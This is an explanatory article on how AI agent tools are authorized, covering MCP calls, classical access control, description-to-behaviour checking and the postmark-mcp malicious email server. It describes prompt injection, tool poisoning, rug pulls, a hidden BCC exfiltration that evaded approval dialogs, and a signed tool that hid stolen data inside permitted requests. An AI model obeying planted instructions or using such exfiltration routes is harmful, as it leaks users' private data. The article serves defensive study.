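# Authorization for AI agent tools: origin, capabilities, observed effects and mismatches with declared behaviour

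## Authorization and how an AI agent calls a tool

Authorization is the process of deciding whether a party may perform a particular action on a particular resource. It comes after authentication, which establishes who the party is. For example, a bank's website authenticates a customer with a password, then authorizes that customer to see only their own account. Much of the theory dates from the 1960s to the 1980s, when many people shared one computer and needed protection from each other's mistakes and malice.

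An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. It acts through tools, which are functions outside the model that search the web, read a file, send an email or run a command. Strangers write many of these tools, describe them in ordinary language and publish them for anyone to install. Once installed, a tool often runs with ambient authority, meaning it has all the permissions of the user's account, whether or not the task needs them.

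A decision about a tool can take into account where it came from, what its code can do, what it did when run, and whether all this matches its description. Vetting determines, before use, whether anyone may install the tool or offer it to an agent, while runtime authorization determines whether a particular call may go ahead. A tool that passes one of these checks may fail the other. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gives the example of network access, which suits a weather query but becomes dangerous once the agent has read sensitive local data.

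### One call from start to finish

Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. The user works in an application called the host, such as a chat program or a code editor. A component of the host, called the client, exchanges messages with MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools. A server may run on the user's machine or on the internet. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the model connects to servers only through the host, which can stop a request.

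Suppose a user asks for the weather in New York. The client has already sent each server a `tools/list` request, and each server has returned its tool definitions. The host puts these definitions and the user's question in the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The official specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), contains the following definition as its first example.

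| Field | Value for this tool | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | `get_weather` | Identifies the tool in a call |
| `title` | Weather Information Provider | Label for people |
| `description` | Get current weather information for a location | Guides the model's choice |
| `inputSchema` | One required text value, `location`, explained as a city name or zip code | Fixes the format of the input |
| `annotations` | None | Would describe the tool's behaviour |

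The model outputs structured text that names `get_weather` and gives "New York" as the location. The tool has not run yet. The client turns this text into a `tools/call` message and sends it to the server, which executes its own code and returns the result, 72°F and partly cloudy. The host adds the result to the context, and the model generates either its reply or another tool call.

Longer tasks repeat the cycle. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes documentation for source code. It has a file server with tools to read and write files, and a fetch server with a tool that retrieves web pages. The model generates tool calls to read some source files, then to fetch a web page about a library the code uses, and finally to write the finished text to disk. The cycle ends when the model gives a final answer or when the agent program stops it, for instance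 after too many calls.

A tool call can be checked at several points in this cycle, but the specification requires only some of these checks and recommends others. Servers must validate their inputs and control access. On the host's side, a person *should* always be able to deny a call, and the application *should* show the inputs to the user before it sends them. The current rules date from a revision of July 28, 2026, which *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) still described as the latest in September. That revision abolished sessions. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, every request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and list of supported features, so a server cannot rely on a check that it made when the connection opened. MCP also has rules for login and access, which mainly concern remote servers. But a standard call has no field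 for what the user originally asked, so the weather server receives "New York" without the reason for the request.

### Annotations, and how far to trust them

The weather tool lacks the `annotations` field, in which a server's author can declare how a tool behaves. MCP has had four behavioural annotations since March 2025, each a yes-or-no value with a default.

| Annotation | Question | Default | What a client might do |
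|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation if yes |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes | Show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties, such as websites? | Yes | Treat the output with suspicion |

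These deliberately cautious defaults require a client to assume that `get_weather` may modify and destroy data, although its description suggests a harmless lookup. In March, the maintainers reported on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that many servers ship without annotations and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

A more basic problem is that a tool's developer also writes its annotations, and can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page, warns programmers never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from an untrusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered what a client could do with a flag it cannot trust. Basil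 Hosmer, another reviewer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to label every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

An annotation cannot be the reason for trusting a server. It becomes useful once the client has another reason to trust the server, for example that the user's employer wrote and runs it. The Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge that most clients trust any server that has been installed. They also distinguish hints from contracts, and argue that when safety depends on a statement being true, the guarantee should come from network controls, a sandbox (a restricted environment in which a program runs) or the authorization layer. Annotations can still improve a confirmation dialog or serve as one input to a policy program that also weighs other signals. An interest group within the project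 is considering six proposed changes, and whether some annotations should describe a result at runtime instead of a tool in advance.

### The classical concepts

Most of the field is organized around the access matrix, a table described in *Protection* (Lampson, 1971). Each row is a domain, meaning a context in which a program runs with certain powers, and each column is an object to be protected, such as a file. Each cell lists what the domain may do to the object, such as read, write or own it. For the documentation agent, the file server's row should contain "read" and "write" under the project folder and nothing under the user's private login keys. Each right can also carry a copy flag, without which a domain cannot pass that right on. In agent systems, users often pass rights to agents and agents pass them to servers, mostly without any such flag.

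Systems don't usually store the whole matrix because most of its cells are blank. They can instead keep an access control list with each object, showing who may use it, or a list with each domain, showing what that domain may use.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives two principles for deciding how many permissions to grant. One of them, least privilege, means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from both errors and attacks. MCP servers often don't follow this principle. Bühler and colleagues note that many run as local subprocesses of the agent and inherit its operating-system privileges, so a file server that needs only one folder can read every folder the agent can.

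Complete mediation, the other principle, requires a check of every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since. A client that asks for approval only once, at installation, relies on such a remembered result for every later call. The specification is stricter about shopping baskets. After a server creates a basket and returns an identifier for it, the server should check on every later call that the caller may use that basket.

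A capability token grants access to an object, whereas a name only identifies it. In 1966 Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave each computation a list of capabilities, each of which points to an object and specifies the permitted actions. Saltzer and Schroeder compare a capability to an unforgeable ticket that is enough to prove the holder's right to enter. In Model Context Protocol, a basket identifier is a name when the server authenticates its callers. On a server without authentication, it works somewhat like a ticket because anyone who has the string can use the basket, and the guidance for such servers is to make the identifier hard to guess and let it expire. An agent that received a capability for only the project folder could not open the login keys, however it phrased the request.

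*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains why one would want such tokens with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them typed the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

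The user had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf with no way to specify whose authority applied. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. He proposed that the user pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass.

An agent can become a confused deputy when it reads a web page on which a stranger has written "send the user's private notes to this address", because the agent has access to the notes and the stranger doesn't. Hardy's remedy stops the attack if the agent holds no capability for the notes. But when the task requires the agent to hold one, the model chooses when to use it, and the stranger's sentence is one of the things that influence that choice.

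Another gap in access control is that it does not track information after a permitted read. The documentation agent has sensible permissions to read private source code and fetch public web pages, but if it puts a line of the code in the URL of a page it requests, the request sends that code off the machine.

In 1976 Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, proposed to control the movement itself. Every object has a security class, and a relation A → B holds when information of class A may flow into class B. An operator ⊕ gives the class of anything that a program computes from several inputs. If a value depends on objects a and b, with classes A and B, it may enter an object of class C only when

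A ⊕ B → C.

With two classes, private and public, information may flow from public to private but not back, and combining the two gives private information (private ⊕ public = private). A text that the agent composes from private code and a public manual is therefore private, and the agent may not send it to a public web address. Denning's model also covers leaks in which nothing is copied. A program that sets b to zero only if a is zero reveals something about a, even when it leaves b unchanged. Similarly, an agent reveals something about a contract to the operators of two web pages if it fetches one page when the contract contains a certain clause and the other when it does not.

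Someone still has to specify which cells, tokens and flows are acceptable. Policy logic expresses those decisions as rules that people can read and a program can evaluate, instead of scattering them through application code. Matt Blaze, Joan Feigenbaum and Jack Lacy named this approach trust management in 1996. An application passes a request, the requester's credentials and the local policy to a general-purpose engine, which checks whether the credentials prove that the request complies with the policy. SecPAL, a language that Microsoft researchers developed about a decade later, states such rules in sentences close to English, in which one party can say that another may read a file, or may decide who reads it. A rule for the documentation agent might permit a write to the project folder if the user asked for documentation and the agent has read nothing from outside the project. The engine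 can apply that rule exactly if another source supplies what the user asked for and what the agent has read.

### Where the concepts fit an agent and where they strain

A single tool call involves two access decisions. The agent requests a tool, and the server then decides on its own which files or services to use to do the work.

| Classical term | When the agent calls the tool | When the server does the work |
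|---|---|---|
| Subject (who acts) | The agent, on behalf of the user | The server, often under the user's account |
| Object (what needs protection) | The tool | Files, network addresses, online accounts |
| Right (which action) | To call this tool with these inputs | To read, write, connect or delete |
| Credential (what proves the right) | An access token for a remote server; for a local one, the fact that the user's own application started it | The user's operating-system account, or a key that the server holds |
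| Enforcement point (where the check happens) | The host, then the server | The operating system, a sandbox or the online service |

A check in one column cannot replace a missing check in the other. The host has access to the tool's name and inputs, but not to what the server's code then does with the user's files. The operating system can detect that a file is being opened, but has no information about the request that led to it.

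The first term in the table that fits agents poorly is "user". In classical systems, a person or an administrator stated permissions in a form the machine could check, such as read-only access for one program to one file. An agent's user writes "clean up old files", and the model must interpret how old, in which folders, and whether a backup counts. Saltzer and Schroeder predicted a version of this problem when they wrote that users make mistakes if they must translate their protection needs into a very different language. With an agent, the model does the translating, and the user may never see the result.

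A confirmation dialog returns the decision to the user, but only for one deletion at a time, and the user must work out whether that deletion serves the purpose. Gaire and colleagues call such human approval the main and often the only defence against the risks of agents. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, developers of autonomous agents regard this approval as friction and prefer to rely on sandboxes.

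The other difficulty concerns the tool's own description, which the table does not list. In Lampson's scheme, the system labels each message with the sender's identity. A program can write anything in the body of a message but cannot alter the label, and the receiver bases its decision on the label. A language model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of web pages as one body of text, and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from planted ones. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material the agent reads, which the model then follows as if it were an instruction from the user. The maintainers cite a demonstration in which the agent read planted text in a calendar event's description through an MCP calendar server, and a tool that runs code on the user's machine did the damage.

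Researchers call the attack tool poisoning when the planted text is in a tool's description. In an example from Bühler and colleagues, an attacker rewrites the description of a tool named `get_company_data` so that the agent reads confidential information from a particular location. MCP's safeguards centre on the user's consent to a call, but the descriptions enter the context when the client lists the tools, before there is any call to approve. Publishers can also alter a definition after approval. *Jumping the line* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, warns that a malicious server can influence the model through its tool descriptions even if no one ever uses the tools. It can also get the model to send data to a second, legitimate server, although the two servers have no connection. A check on every call would still catch the harmful call to the legitimate server, but only if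 the check can detect that the user never wanted it.

For this reason, the danger of a tool depends partly on which other tools the agent can use. The writer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, takes in content from untrusted sources and can send messages out. A tool that searches email provides the first of these and probably the second. Its description can't show whether it endangers anyone, because that depends on what else the user has connected.

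### Two ambiguous words and four measures

"Capability" has two nearly opposite meanings in writing about agent tools. In the tradition of Dennis and Van Horn, a capability is a token that permits whoever holds it to act. In Ravindran and Deochake, and in much other work on tool security, it is a finding about what a tool can do, such as open network connections or start other programs. This kind of finding, also called a characterized capability, grants no permission and may well be a reason to refuse it. MCP uses "capabilities" in a third, technical sense, for the protocol features that a client or server supports.

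"Provenance" also has two uses. Tool provenance is evidence about who published the tool, from what source code, and whether it has changed since. Data provenance is a record of where a value in a call came from, for example whether the user typed an email address or the agent found it on a web page. It resembles Denning's classes, which travel with information as programs combine it. Good tool provenance does not protect against a bad address, because a mail tool from a reputable publisher will still deliver the user's notes to whatever recipient the model supplies.

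Tests of defences against prompt injection usually measure an attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the attacker's intended action takes place. This rate depends on which attacks the test includes, so a defence that stops every attack on a published list may still fail against someone who studies the defence and writes a new attack.

For programs that sort tools into malicious and benign, three other measures are standard. Precision is the share of the tools a detector flags that really are malicious. Recall is the share of the malicious tools that the detector flags. F1 combines them into one number between 0 and 1, their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high:

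F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A detector with a good F1 on a test set can still raise many false alarms in use, because test sets for tool security often contain a far larger share of malicious tools than a registry would. For example, if a test set has 100 tools, 10 of them malicious, and a detector flags 12 tools, 8 of them correctly, its precision is 67% (8/12), its recall is 80% (8/10) and its F1 is 0.73. With the same error rates on a registry of 10,000 tools, 10 of them malicious, the detector would again find 8 malicious tools but would also flag about 444 harmless ones, and its precision would drop below 2%.

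## Checking software against its declared behaviour before AI agents

People were downloading programs from strangers and running them with ambient authority long before AI agents. Around 2000, a digital signature could prove who had published a program, but this was little help if the user had never heard of the publisher. A monitor could prompt the user to approve each suspicious action, but the user could not tell whether approving one would let the program finish or only lead to another prompt. Analysing the code in advance avoided these interruptions, but it worked well only on source code, and most programs were distributed as machine code.

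### Model-carrying code

*Model-carrying code (MCC)* (Sekar, Ramakrishnan et al., 2001) proposes a method that lets users check what a program can do before they run it. *Model-Carrying Code* (Sekar, Venkatakrishnan et al., 2003) describes a working version for Linux. The publisher ships the program with a model of its security-relevant behaviour, a compact map of its system calls. These are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to the internet. Programs need them to affect anything outside themselves.

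To make the model, the publisher runs the program on a set of tests while a logger records each system call, its inputs and where in the code it came from. A learning algorithm merges the records into an automaton, a diagram of states and the calls that lead from one to the next. The algorithm also learns how calls are related, for example that the program writes to the same file it opened earlier. Without this, the model would show that the program writes something but not where.

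The user's policy states what untrusted programs may do. Before a program runs, a verifier searches the program's model for any path that breaks the policy and summarizes all the conflicts at once. The user can then reject the program or relax the policy. Once the model satisfies the policy, the program starts, and a monitor in the operating system follows its calls through the model and stops the program at the first call the model does not allow.

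The argument for safety is short. Let B be the set of all sequences of system calls that the program can produce, M the set that the model allows, and P the set that the policy allows. Then

if B ⊆ M and M ⊆ P, then B ⊆ P.

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand set. The publisher does not need to know anyone's policy, and the user does not need to analyse the program, because both work with the much simpler model. Checking the two containments takes very different amounts of work.

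| Containment | How Sekar and colleagues establish it | Cost in their tests |
|---|---|---|
| M ⊆ P | A verifier searches the model before the program runs | Under 2 milliseconds, plus a person's time to resolve conflicts |
| B ⊆ M | A monitor stops the program at the first call outside the model | The program runs 2.4% to 30% slower and may stop halfway |

Making the model also takes the publisher time, but only once. Recording slows the test runs by 40% to 200%, and learning the model from a long record takes a few minutes.

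The monitor enforces B ⊆ M by cutting off any behaviour outside the model, but does not prove it. Sekar and colleagues would have preferred a proof, but proofs about machine code were too difficult, and a model learned from tests contains only the behaviour the tests triggered. A model derived from source code can be guaranteed to include everything the program does, but it may also include sequences that never happen, which produce false conflicts with the policy.

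### A worked example

Sekar and colleagues illustrate the method with a small program that looks for attacks in a web server's log. The program downloads a pattern typical of an attack, searches the log for it and writes any matches to a file. The user's first policy forbids all internet connections and file writes. The table follows the model from start to finish.

| System calls in the model | First policy | Relaxed policy |
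|---|---|---|
| `socket`: prepare an internet connection | Conflict | Allowed, since no sensitive file is open yet |
| `connect`, `send`, `recv`: fetch the pattern | No rule | No rule |
| `open` the web log for reading | Allowed | Allowed, but no new `socket` after this |
| `open` `/tmp/logfile` for writing | Conflict | Allowed, since the file is in `/tmp` |
| `close` the connection | Allowed | Allowed |
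| `read` the log and `write` matches, repeatedly | Allowed | Allowed |

The relaxed policy permits writing in the temporary directory, and permits new connections until the program opens a sensitive file. Every path through the model now satisfies the policy, so M ⊆ P and the program may start.

Suppose an attacker takes control of the running program and tries to send the log away. Opening a new connection would violate both the policy and the model. But the original connection is still open when the program opens the log, and the relaxed policy has no rule against sending over it. The monitor would still stop this attack because the model contains no `send` after that point, which is a good reason to enforce the model instead of the looser policy. If the publisher had included that `send` in the model from the start, however, the verifier would have found no conflict and the log would have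 leaked, because the containment argument guarantees only that the program does nothing the policy forbids.

The log analyser http-analyze created two directories and dozens of files. The verifier summarised these operations in a few lines for the user to approve, whereas a simple monitor would have prompted the user nearly 100 times. In the experience of Sekar and colleagues, users give up after about three such prompts and either discard the program or click "yes to all".

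When the monitor stops a program, either the publisher lied in the model or the tests missed some legitimate behaviour. The user can't tell which, so the only safe response is to stop the program either way. Sekar and colleagues expected such stops to be rare because most publishers are honest and test their programs, but they didn't measure this. They also suggested that publishers sign their models. A user who trusts the signature can skip the monitor and rely on evidence of origin, instead of enforcement, for B ⊆ M.

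The method does not track information flow, the subject of Denning's lattice. The relaxed policy makes up for this by banning new connections after any sensitive read, whatever the program would send. That works for a log analyser, but it would rule out a mail program that needs to open a private document and then send it.

### Android permissions and WHYPER

Android, Google's phone operating system, brought a cruder kind of declaration to a mass market. Each app lists the permissions it requests, such as reading contacts or recording audio, and in the early 2010s users had to accept the list when they installed the app. Android enforces the list, much as the monitor enforces a model. However, the list doesn't specify the order of actions. Like access control in general, it also doesn't specify where data may go after a permitted read. Bühler and colleagues have since adapted this kind of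 list to MCP servers.

Most users did not understand these lists, so researchers turned to the descriptions in the app store. *WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) presents a program that searches a description for a sentence explaining why the app needs a given permission. The program parses each sentence into actions and the things they act on, then compares these with a chart of what the permission covers, taken from Android's documentation for programmers. For contacts, the chart includes email addresses and the action of sending things to them. The program could therefore recognize an offer to share yoga exercises with friends by email as a reason to read contacts, although the word "contact" does not appear.

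The team tested WHYPER on 581 popular apps that requested access to contacts, the calendar or the microphone. At least two team members read each of the 9,953 sentences in the descriptions, and they agreed that 763 explained why an app needed a permission. WHYPER picked out 751 sentences, 622 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 82.8% and a recall of 81.5%. A keyword search had about the same recall, but its precision was about 42 percentage points lower. For example, it counted "contact me if there is a bad translation" as a reason to read the address book. WHYPER's accuracy was 97.3%, but a program that rejected every sentence would have scored 92%.

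Some of WHYPER's errors came from gaps in vocabulary. It missed a game in which the player blows into the microphone to put out a candle, because nothing in Android's documentation connects blowing with recording. Adding two such phrases by hand raised recall for the microphone by about seven points. WHYPER also accepted "You can now turn recordings into ringtones" as a reason to record audio, although the app only needs existing recordings. This kind of error is more dangerous for users because it suppresses a warning about an unexplained permission.

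All these figures measure how well WHYPER interprets sentences, not how well it finds harmful apps. Pandita and colleagues say they do not try to detect lies. For example, if a spying app is described as a voice recorder, the description fully explains its use of the microphone.

### CHABADA

*Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia et al., 2014) presents CHABADA, a program that compares apps' descriptions with their code, on the assumption that apps with similar descriptions should behave similarly. The team started with 22,521 free apps from Google's store. One statistical method sorted the words in their descriptions into 30 topics, and another grouped apps with a similar mix of topics into 32 clusters, such as "navigation and travel". CHABADA then extracted from each app's code the calls to Android functions that require a permission, and ranked the apps in each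 cluster by how unusual their calls were.

One app, a guide to restaurants and pubs in London, used the internet and the phone's location, as other travel apps did. Unlike most of them, it also read the phone number, the device's identifier and the user's accounts, and sent this information to an advertising service that its description did not mention.

To test the rankings, the team examined the five most unusual apps in each cluster, 160 in all. They classified 42 (26%) as malicious, 20 (13%) as dubious and 98 (61%) as benign. One author classified all the apps, spending two to five minutes on each, and the team acknowledges the risk of bias. Some of the benign apps were in the wrong cluster. A racing game was grouped with language apps because its short description mentioned that it supported several languages.

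The team also tested CHABADA on 172 known malicious apps, without training it on any malware. Many were copies of legitimate apps with harmful code added, and the team paired them with store descriptions, often those of the originals. Kuznetsov, Gorla and colleagues later improved the results in *Mining Android Apps for Anomalies* (2014) by giving more weight to rare calls, removing unusual apps from the training data and tuning the classifier automatically.

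| Method | Malicious apps flagged | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CHABADA, clusters based on descriptions | 56% | 16% |
| The same classifier, using the store's own categories | 47% | 16% |
| The same classifier, without clusters | 24% | 15% |
| Improved version by Kuznetsov and colleagues | 74% | about 11% |

CHABADA detected more than twice as much malware when it compared each app with apps that had similar descriptions. But even in this test, where about 7% of the apps were malicious, only about one in five of the apps that the original version flagged was malware.

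CHABADA also can't distinguish common behaviour from acceptable behaviour. In one cluster, so many apps collected personal data for advertisers that it flagged two poker games for *not* doing so. Gorla and colleagues note that if the London guide's description had disclosed its advertising, the app would have fallen into a cluster of advertising apps and no longer stood out. A dishonest developer could exploit this by writing a description that places an app among others with the same permissions.

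### When the declaration is prose

With model-carrying code, a machine can follow the automaton to decide whether a sequence of calls belongs to M. A description in ordinary language does not define such a set. Nobody can calculate whether "find restaurants near you" includes sending a phone number to an advertiser, and two careful readers may disagree. The containment B ⊆ M therefore cannot be checked mechanically, and a monitor has no exact boundary to enforce. Someone must also interpret the description before a verifier can compare it with a policy.

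WHYPER and CHABADA address easier questions than containment. WHYPER tests whether any sentence in an app's description gives a reason for a permission, and CHABADA tests whether an app behaves like others with similar descriptions. Both are evaluated by error rates over many apps, so they can help a store decide which apps to inspect first but can't guarantee that any one app is safe. Gorla and colleagues, who developed CHABADA, concede that only a human can properly interpret a description.

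Omissions are a further problem. Under model-carrying code, any behaviour missing from the model stops the program, and publishers can avoid this by testing thoroughly. Descriptions, however, normally omit some behaviour. *AutoCog* (Qu, Rastogi and colleagues, 2014) measured this with a program that learned from descriptions themselves which phrases go with which permissions, for example that depositing a check goes with the camera. On a test with 11 permissions, it reached a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 92.0%. The team then ran it on 45,811 apps and found that only 9.1% had descriptions that accounted for all their permissions, so a store that rejected every app with an unexplained permission would have had to reject about nine out of ten.

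Many of these omissions have innocent causes. In *Revisiting the Description-to-Behavior Fidelity in Android applications* (2016), Yu, Luo and colleagues pointed out that the store limits the length of descriptions, and that developers often request permissions their apps never use. One exercise app's description did not explain why it needed the user's location, although its privacy policy did. Another app requested the location but had no code that used it. By adding privacy policies and code to the comparison, Yu and colleagues removed between 8.1% and 65.5% of the false alarms raised by earlier methods. However, an app could now pass because of a sentence in a privacy policy that its users may never have opened.

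Careless and deceptive developers can leave the same gap in a description. Gorla and colleagues found that Yahoo's official mail app could send text messages for no stated reason, and classed it as dubious, not malicious. The London guide's description also did not mention the data the app collected. The two apps differed in what they did with their access, which nobody could tell from the descriptions.

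Language models now do much of this reading. *PrivacyAssist* (2026) describes a system in which a model compares an Android app's permissions with the data collection its developer declares, and warns the user about inconsistencies. According to the survey *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (2026), models can also turn the results of code analysis into plain language for comparison with an app's stated policies. There is still a trade-off between missed problems and false alarms. *SCOPE* (2026) reports a test in which models judged whether 100 explanations of permissions were acceptably worded. GPT-4o caught every bad explanation but also flagged 23% of the good ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 raised no false alarms but missed 30% to 35% of the bad ones. These are older models, and newer ones may do better. The test covered only wording, such as vague or threatening phrases,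 and not whether the explanations were true.

Another approach returns to declarations that a machine can check. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this to skills, packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. It aims to prove, before anyone deploys a skill, that the agent's behaviour stays within the capabilities the skill declares. A policy program that checks requests as they arrive can refuse a forbidden request, but it does not prove beforehand that the agent could never make one.

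## The postmark-mcp incident and what a tool's origin can prove

Few people analyse a tool's code before they install it, and many rely on the name of the company that appears to have made it. In September 2025 an attacker exploited this trust with an email tool called postmark-mcp. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

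### What happened

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, Postmark employee Jabal Torres created an MCP server for the service. The code was public on GitHub, but Postmark says it had not published the server on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Someone with the npm account "phanpak" copied the code and published it there as postmark-mcp.

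By Koi's count, the copy did only what users expected for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added a line that put an outside address in the blind copy (BCC) field of outgoing emails. The dates below come from Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*, The Hacker News (2025) and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
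|---|---|
| September 15 | phanpak publishes version 1.0.0 on npm |
| September 17 | Version 1.0.16 adds the hidden recipient; 1.0.18 appears the same day |
| September 25 | The package is gone from npm |
| September 26 | The database lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16 |

In version 1.0.18, whose code Snyk published, the `sendEmail` tool accepts eight inputs, including the recipient, subject and text, but none for a blind copy. The host can show these inputs to the user for approval, but the server adds the hidden recipient only after it receives the call. The server then reports that it sent the email and repeats the recipient and subject, without the extra address. A user who carefully checked every call before approving it would therefore have noticed nothing. The server made its usual request to Postmark, which delivered the extra copy, so the server itself did not contact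 the attacker's domain.

Koi wrote that the tool copied every email. But in the code that Snyk published, a separate tool for sending emails from templates doesn't have the extra line.

The two companies also disagree about the attacker. Koi described a software engineer from Paris with a real name and legitimate projects, and speculated about why such a person might betray their users. Postmark described an impostor who built up trust and then abused it. The dates fit Postmark's account better, because the harmless versions lasted only about two days. The code also listed Torres as its author.

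### Reach and response

The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total, while Koi reported 1,500 a week. From its weekly figure, Koi made what it called a "guestimate" that the attacker received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that 20% of the downloads were in active use, which it counted as about 300 organizations, and that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Counting each download as an organization probably inflates the estimate, since one developer may download several versions and automated systems also download packages. Neither Koi nor Postmark reported how many emails the attacker actually received.

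The developer did not reply when Koi asked for an explanation, but did delete the package from npm. The deletion prevented new installations, but existing copies continued to add the hidden recipient. Postmark told users to uninstall the package, check their email logs and consider changing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

### What evidence of origin would have shown

When a tool becomes harmful after users have approved it, the change is called a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists several forms, including a rewritten description, a new server address, a compromised dependency and new code behind an unchanged interface, as happened here. Tool provenance can reveal some of these changes, depending on what it covers.

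A publisher can sign a package with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the publisher gives out. The check fails if even one byte of the package has changed. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes, but it doesn't prove that the package is harmless, because phanpak could have signed the malicious version 1.0.16 as easily as the harmless ones.

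Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, used a signed tool that extracts text from documents to demonstrate the problem. The tool secretly kept data from earlier calls and added it to its next request to a text-recognition service it was allowed to use. The signature was valid because it covered the hidden code too. A security program that restricts network connections blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address, but missed the data hidden in the allowed requests in all three trials. In a real case, signed releases of XZ, a widely used compression program, contained a backdoor.

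A build record adds evidence of where the package's code came from. A build service fetches the source code from a repository, builds the package and signs a statement that lists the repository, the exact revision and a hash of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice two different files never have the same one. A genuine record would have named the repository the package was built from, which phanpak controlled, rather than Postmark's. Anyone who looked in phanpak's repository could have read the extra line. But phanpak could also have provided no record, and its absence would hardly have stood out, since *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) describes signatures and build records as largely absent from the MCP ecosystem.

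A registry entry can connect a tool's name to an account or internet domain that its publisher controls. With such an entry, phanpak could have shown control of the phanpak account, but not of Postmark's domain. A user who insisted on a name based on that domain would have rejected the package, but the entry would not have protected someone who searched for "postmark" and took the first result.

Users can also pin a version, which means telling the installer to use exactly that version until they choose another. Pinning 1.0.15 would have protected users, but anyone who first installed 1.0.16 and pinned it would have kept the malicious code even after it disappeared from npm. Pinning gives other people time to examine an update, in this case about eight days, but it also delays security fixes.

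Finally, a client can store a hash of the tool's definition and compare it with the definition it receives later. The security company Socket shows code from an AI toolkit by the software company Vercel that does this for each tool's description, input format and title. This check would have detected nothing in postmark-mcp. According to Snyk, the only notable code change between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 was in how the server filled in the outgoing email, so the definition and its hash stayed the same. A hash of the whole package would have changed, but it would also have changed with each harmless update over the previous two days.

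### ETDI, a proposal for signed definitions

Three months before the incident, *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposed an extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, that combines several of these measures. A publisher signs a definition that contains the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. Any change to the tool, including to how it works, requires a new version with a new signature. The client stores the version, hash and permissions that the user approved and checks later definitions against them.

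| What the client receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| An invalid signature | Rejects the tool |
| A tool it has never seen | Asks the user for approval |
| An approved version with the same hash | Continues without asking |
| An approved version with a different hash | Records possible tampering and asks again |
| A newer version | Asks again |
| An older version | Records a warning and follows local policy |

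Bhatt and colleagues give the example of an attacker who copies every detail of a document scanner, including its maker's name, "TrustedSoft Inc." With standard MCP, the user sees two identical tools. With ETDI, the client checks the signature with the real company's public key and rejects the copy, because the attacker doesn't have the matching private key. The client must first have the right public key, which Bhatt and colleagues suggest distributing with the host application or through a trusted registry.

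If an ETDI definition had named Postmark as the provider of postmark-mcp, the signature check would have failed, provided that Postmark had registered a key. But phanpak could have signed the tool under their own name, and then every check would have passed. Version 1.0.16 changed nothing in the definition, so the client would have had no reason to ask for approval again. ETDI's rules would have required phanpak to declare the change, but a client cannot detect a publisher's failure to do so. The code of 1.0.18 still reported the server's version to clients as 1.0.0.

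ETDI can also optionally use OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access to online services. An identity provider, such as a company that manages logins, then issues tokens that link a publisher to a particular version of a tool. The client accepts tokens only from providers it trusts, and a provider can revoke the tokens it issues. Another extension adds a policy engine that can refuse a particular call to an approved tool, for example because of the file it would open or the time of day. Bhatt and colleagues published sample code but reported no experiments, so it is unknown how often users would refuse a harmful update when asked.

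### Why a remote server can change behind the same hash

A local server's code is at least on the user's machine, where a client can hash it. A remote server sends the client only its tool definitions and results, while the code runs on someone else's computer. The operator can replace that code at any time without changing the definitions.

Let d be the definition the user approved and f the function that the server carried out at the time. The client stores the hash H(d). Later it receives a definition d′, while the server now carries out a function f′. If the hashes match, then

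H(d′) = H(d) implies d′ = d, but not f′ = f.

Saving a copy of the definition in one's own program does not help either. Vercel's tool for doing this protects against changed descriptions, but the program still calls the original server.

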